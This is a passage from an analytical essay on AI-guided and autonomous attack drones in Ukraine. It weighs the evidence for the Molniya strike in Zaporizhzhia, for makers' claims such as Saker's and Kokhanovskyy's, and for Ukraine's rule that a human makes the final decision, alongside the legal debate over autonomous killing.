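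CSIS reports that about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones were launched in September 2025 and that every mass-produced version has basic AI functions. Terminal guidance was therefore standard on a cheap drone in mass use three months after the Institute for the Study of War's paper. The launch figure does not measure how often pilots needed the guidance.

In 2026 a version of the Russian Molniya drone with AI appeared over Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian forces first shot down drones of this type in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). By 3 July they were in mass use in Zaporizhzhia, according to Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026). Three days later one exploded beside a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men.

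The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) report the findings of a New York Times investigation into the strike. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Their computers were small commercial modules from Nvidia. The memory of one was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read it. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the software would recognise and attack.

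The investigators reconstructed the attack from this. Someone programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and the software picked its own target on the approach, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody could have stopped the drone once it was in the air. An operator can also control a drone without radio through a fibre-optic cable, but neither account mentions one. The code is better evidence of target selection than any video of a hit, because it indicates what the software was searching for. It does not prove what happened in the last seconds, and because the drone missed, the point of impact does not confirm which object it had selected. The Times's reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does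 not appear in their article. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its own, which helps identify the hardware but does not show what it did.

Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. That wording does not rule out an earlier Ukrainian case, a 2024 test that Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats as reported but unconfirmed.

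This Molniya easily meets the broad definition. Whether it meets the narrow one depends on what the target was. If the target was the propane tank, the drone qualifies, because software selected the tank. But a person chose the petrol station, and one could argue that the station was the target and the tank only the place to hit it, just as a guided missile may aim for the weak spot on an armoured vehicle. The UN group's chair drew a similar line between a specific group of targets and a class of them. The investigators' view that the propane tank was the target seems more natural to me, because the software had to search for an object that nobody had marked, but a lawyer could defend either view. On either view, software did not choose to attack the three people who died.

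### Ukrainian drones and the boxes on the screen

The best-documented Ukrainian system is the Bumblebee. According to its maker's sales pamphlet, it had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, and pilots told The New York Times that they had flown thousands more since. The maker also advertised an "over 70-percent direct-hit rate via autonomous terminal guidance". This is the only hit rate available for any of these four drones, and it is unclear whether it covers every launch or only the flights in which the pilot locked onto a target. An officer who integrates new technology into a brigade that flies Bumblebees said that AI-enhanced weapons in general tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control.

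In April 2025, two Bumblebee drones attacked a Russian armoured vehicle that carried a jammer and heavy anti-drone protection. The first hit did not stop the vehicle, but the second did. Russian engineers, who had no reason to exaggerate the drone's abilities, examined a captured Bumblebee and concluded that it could operate in total radio silence.

The Bumblebee's software steers the drone and also draws bright green squares around soldiers, vehicles and bunkers in the video, often before the pilot has noticed them. It therefore helps with the third step of an attack, recognising what is there, as well as performing the fifth. At the end of 2025 a person still had to designate the target, so the drone did not meet the narrow definition. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview about drone autonomy, reports that in March 2026 soldiers described the Bumblebee as able to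 work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. They may have meant only that it finishes an attack alone after a pilot has locked it onto a target. But the drone already recognises targets and steers itself into them, and its developers send out new software remotely, so an update could remove the need for a person to choose the target.

Other Ukrainian software already does some of the searching. The company X-Drone has trained drones to look for a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it without a pilot. If its founder's account is accurate, a drone searching this way would meet both definitions. The founder told the Times that X-Drone had supplied more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons by late 2025, but many of these probably work more like the Bumblebee. A pilot who had flown over 100 missions with the software described going to a target that reconnaissance had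 already found and handing over only the final attack.

Onboard targeting has kept spreading. Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 200 companies working on drones with AI in August 2026, and 46 such products on the state's online marketplace for soldiers, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою*. The products include modules for target recognition and terminal guidance, so the count covers both software that advises a pilot and software that steers the drone. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov described Russia's Shahed MS001, a long-range attack drone, as able to see, decide and strike without outside commands. The MS001 carries the same kind of Nvidia computer as the V2U, but that does not prove that software chooses the target.

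At the end of 2025, drones under full human control were still far more common than those with some autonomy, and they caused most battlefield wounds. McAuliffe wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (September 2026) that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years.

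A month later Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, published a report by Martyshchenko and Kuzakov, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*. The headline means "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator", which would describe a drone that meets the narrow definition, but the soldier quoted beneath it describes a more limited capability. He says that you may not even see the target, but the AI detects it from a kilometre away and marks it with a little square. That is twice the distance at which the Ukrainian manufacturer's cameras had failed in May 2025. The Bumblebee gives its pilots the same kind of help, and a person can still decide whether to attack what is in the square. But a pilot who cannot make out the target has to trust the software about what it is, so approving the attack involves much less human judgement than the choice Lipa and Bober made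 over their map.

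## Makers' claims of fully autonomous kills in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone makers have twice told reporters that drones attacked targets no human had chosen. The first claim, in 2023, was about attacks on vehicles. In the second, in June 2026, a manufacturer said drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier.

### The Saker Scout

Saker, a Ukrainian company that began by making AI for small businesses, builds the Saker Scout, a quadcopter that carries three kilograms of explosives up to 12 kilometres. Robophilosophy's *Autonomously Attacking Drones* summarises a Forbes article of 17 October 2023 in which the developers "confirmed" that Scouts were striking Russian forces autonomously. The software could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and kept working under jamming. David Hambling, who wrote the article, had also been one of the first to report the UN's passage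 on Libya.

Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* reports that Saker claimed to have fielded the weapon and that its officials spoke of autonomous attacks on a small scale. New Scientist went further and called this the first confirmed use of a killer robot, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered autonomous attack drone*. "Confirmed" is too strong a word for a company's claim about its own product. The Decoder's article adds that there were no confirmed casualties.

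Like the Kargu-2, the Scout has more than one mode. A pilot can fly it by hand, and it can also work as a reconnaissance drone or attack by itself, so its presence at the front doesn't show that anyone used the autonomous attack mode. In Espreso's *Saker Scout AI drone opens era of powerful changes on battlefield*, the military expert Riabykh described its main task as entering an area, recognising targets and sending other drones to attack them. A Scout could do this without striking anything itself.

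The accounts also disagree about what the drone attacks. Foreign Affairs describes it as deciding "who to kill", but The Decoder reports that it attacks objects such as tanks, not people, although the explosion may kill people nobody ordered it to kill. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* calls the concern about those deaths "somewhat spurious", because an artillery shell does the same. The comparison is fair for the deaths but not for the choice of target, because somebody decides where a shell should land, whereas a Scout in its attack mode would pick one tank out of whatever it found. If Saker's account is true, the drone selected its own targets in 2023, and only an attack aimed at people could be a later "first".

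### The test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported that claim, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to the magazine at a Ukrainian embassy press event in London.

Kokhanovskyy said that the Ukrainian military had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports that the drones were programmed to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, after which they switched to a "Terminator mode" and an AI model began to search for targets. They sent back no video and had no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and he gave the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

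In this account, people chose the area and the route, and software selected and attacked the targets. The drones would meet even the narrow definition of a killer robot, and more clearly than the Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, because nobody had chosen even a specific site, such as a petrol station, for them to attack.

Kokhanovskyy's role in the test is harder to establish. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* describes the drones as his. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, a Hungarian report, calls him the head of Aero Center and relays his statement that the company took no part, although he has first-hand knowledge of the project. dev.ua lists him as a co-owner of Aero Center, and Tom's Hardware calls him a drone maker and technology supplier. These descriptions are consistent if he supplied technology for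 the test before joining his present company. A supplier would know what the software was designed to do and probably how the drones were set, but might have learned about the soldiers' deaths from someone else.

He also wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that need a human only for the last step. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the London event said the government was already discussing looser rules with defence companies. A story about a successful test would help his case for changing the rules. Still, a salesman inventing a story would probably have made it more impressive than ten drones, at most three things hit and no repeat in two years.

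### What killed the soldiers

Even if the piloted drones did find two bodies and a wrecked truck, the ten quadcopters may not have been responsible. Chasiv Yar was a heavily contested town, and shelling, mines or an ordinary piloted drone could have killed soldiers there. An inspection after the attack can tie the deaths to the test only if someone knows what the area looked like beforehand, or if the damage matches the warheads. None of the accounts mentions pictures from before the launch or gives the time between the launch and the inspection.

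The missing data link is the main reason to think that no human chose the targets, but it also means that no operator watched or recorded the strikes. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University's Central Asia Forum, makes the general point in Small Wars Journal that weapons without a link may leave no operator logs or video, so armies can more easily deny a violation. The lack of records also makes it easier for a manufacturer to exaggerate a success.

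The drones may also have killed the soldiers without selecting them as targets. If the two men were in the truck or standing next to it, the software may have recognised only a vehicle, and the test would then be much like what Saker described in 2023. Kokhanovskyy's remark that the drones kill everything they see implies that the target profile included people, but it describes what the drones were meant to do and does not establish which object each drone dived at.

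If the drones did hit the men or the truck, there is little doubt that the software chose the target, because nobody could see the area through the cameras and nobody had entered the position of a particular truck. The main doubt here is what caused the deaths, whereas in Libya it was whether any drone had been in its autonomous mode.

| | Libya, 2020 | Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
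| Source | UN investigators, with no source given for the key sentence | One named drone maker |
| Autonomous mode | The drones "were programmed" for it; no particular attack described | Switched on for one mission by ten drones |
| Deaths | None attributed to the Kargu-2 | "A couple of soldiers" |
| Published video or wreckage of the attack | None | None |
| Source's interest | No obvious one | Sells drones and wants looser rules |
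| Response | The maker and a Turkish official denied it | Kyiv has not confirmed it |

Kokhanovskyy's claim is the more useful of the two because it is specific enough to be disproved. The military unit could release its flight plans or the inspection footage, and Russian records might show who died there. But investigators who don't sell drones are better witnesses than a manufacturer. Kokhanovskyy's claim would establish much more than the other if it were true, but it isn't much better supported.

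Press coverage overstated this case too, and faster. The Libyan story lost its qualifications as other outlets repeated it, whereas New Scientist's own headline about Ukraine was unqualified from the start. Futurism's *Dawn's Uncertain Light* announced the first "confirmed" death from a fully autonomous weapon. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, also calls it the first confirmed instance. "A couple of soldiers" became two in Small Wars Journal and several in dev.ua. Smith put it better in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, writing that this, if accurate, would be the clearest public account yet of such killings.

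No corroboration emerged that summer. On 17 August, Mako wrote that Kyiv was unlikely ever to confirm the test. Two days later, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* described Kokhanovskyy's statements as still the only evidence. In September, Dubow's *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026) called the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia the first. The physical evidence for that case is much better.

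### Ukraine's rule on human decisions

Ukraine's official position is that a human makes the final decision to attack, but accounts of the rule differ. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage. dev.ua describes a ban on AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel, while Mako describes a ban on AI in the final stage of any interception. Mako's version can't be literally right, since Ukrainian pilots routinely use terminal guidance. Presumably the ministry lets software steer a drone into a target that a person has approved.

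UNITED24 Media also writes that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, which seems inconsistent with a ban. The ministry may have a working rule but no published doctrine. The accounts describe the rule as current but don't say whether it applied in 2024, so the test may have violated it, been exempt from it or predated it.

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre that the ministry founded in March 2026, spoke to Reuters two days after New Scientist's story appeared. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, reports that Ukraine's principle is to keep a human in the loop for combat decisions, but that Tsvok thought AI could eventually outpace people. Tsvok wants a single operating system that recommends decisions to commanders at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. *Питання не в тому як досягти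 100 автономності* (2026), an LB.ua interview from later that month, gives the AI centre's position that the question is not how to reach 100 per cent autonomy. Tsvok also called AI Ukraine's asymmetric answer to Russia's larger numbers. An army short of soldiers will struggle to supply a pilot for every drone, so using AI to offset Russia's numbers makes it harder to keep a human in the loop.

President Zelensky dismissed the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, in July. Fedorov had put AI at the centre of the ministry's plans, and in September he announced an "Army of Robots", a private initiative to replace people on the battlefield, according to Farrell (2026), in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*. RBC-Ukraine's *Рік до війни без людей?* (2026) reports that Zelensky warned that AI as well as people might be making battlefield decisions as early as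 next year, and gave this as a reason to reach peace first. The same article states that a commander or operator keeps the final decision to fire in most combat systems, which falls well short of a prohibition on autonomous firing.

### Whether a line was crossed

New Scientist asked academics for their reactions, among them Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute. Tom's Hardware reports two of the reactions without naming the academics. One called the news horrendous and a theft of human dignity. This objection would apply even if the drone recognised every enemy soldier perfectly, because it would still kill people whom no human had considered. Someone who holds this view has reason to object to the mode even if the test killed nobody.

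The other academic thought the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop works better militarily. Three hits at most from ten drones is consistent with that, and so is the fact that the test wasn't repeated. But Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that the project had stalled because of the restrictions. We can't say much about how well the drones worked without knowing how many of the ten found anything to attack.

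*Line Crossed?* argues that the difference between "AI-assisted" and "AI-decided" is collapsing. The test is a poor example of this, because the difference was clear when nobody saw the targets or could call the drones back. The argument fits ordinary drones better. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a faster and seemingly authoritative machine. A pilot who approves a small square around something too distant to make out is close to what Hoskins describes, but can still refuse. His criticism is a reason to give operators more time and better pictures rather than to treat their approval as worthless.

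Hoskins expects a state that faces an existential threat to use whatever weapons it has, even though that will clash with international law to some extent. This is plausible, but it would be a weak justification for using autonomous weapons, because the laws of war bind the defender as much as the aggressor. Drones that really kill everything they see would also kill the wounded and surrendering soldiers whom Nasu worried about in Libya. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told the same outlet that there was clearly a need for clarity.

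Mako asks whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state would answer for an unlawful killing. For a mission like the one Kokhanovskyy describes, the obvious first candidate is the commander who ordered the launch, and Mako accepts that commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they employ. Proving what happened would be harder. Mako wants Washington to specify when US forces may take humans out of the loop, and prefers international standards for testing and accountability to a total ban that adversaries might ignore. Gordon (2026), in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, also calls for limits now that armies are testing AI-guided drones in real wars.

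McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert at the University of Notre Dame, fears that battlefield incentives will completely override human judgements about proportionate force and sparing civilians. Jamming creates much of that incentive. International rules have done little to prevent this so far. RBC-Ukraine cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats had a provision on human control of lethal AI removed from a UN draft in late September. But Kokhanovskyy's account is evidence against McAuliffe's prediction. If it is true, Ukraine had a weapon in 2024 that could hunt soldiers without a pilot, and its own restrictions kept the project from going further for two years during a war.
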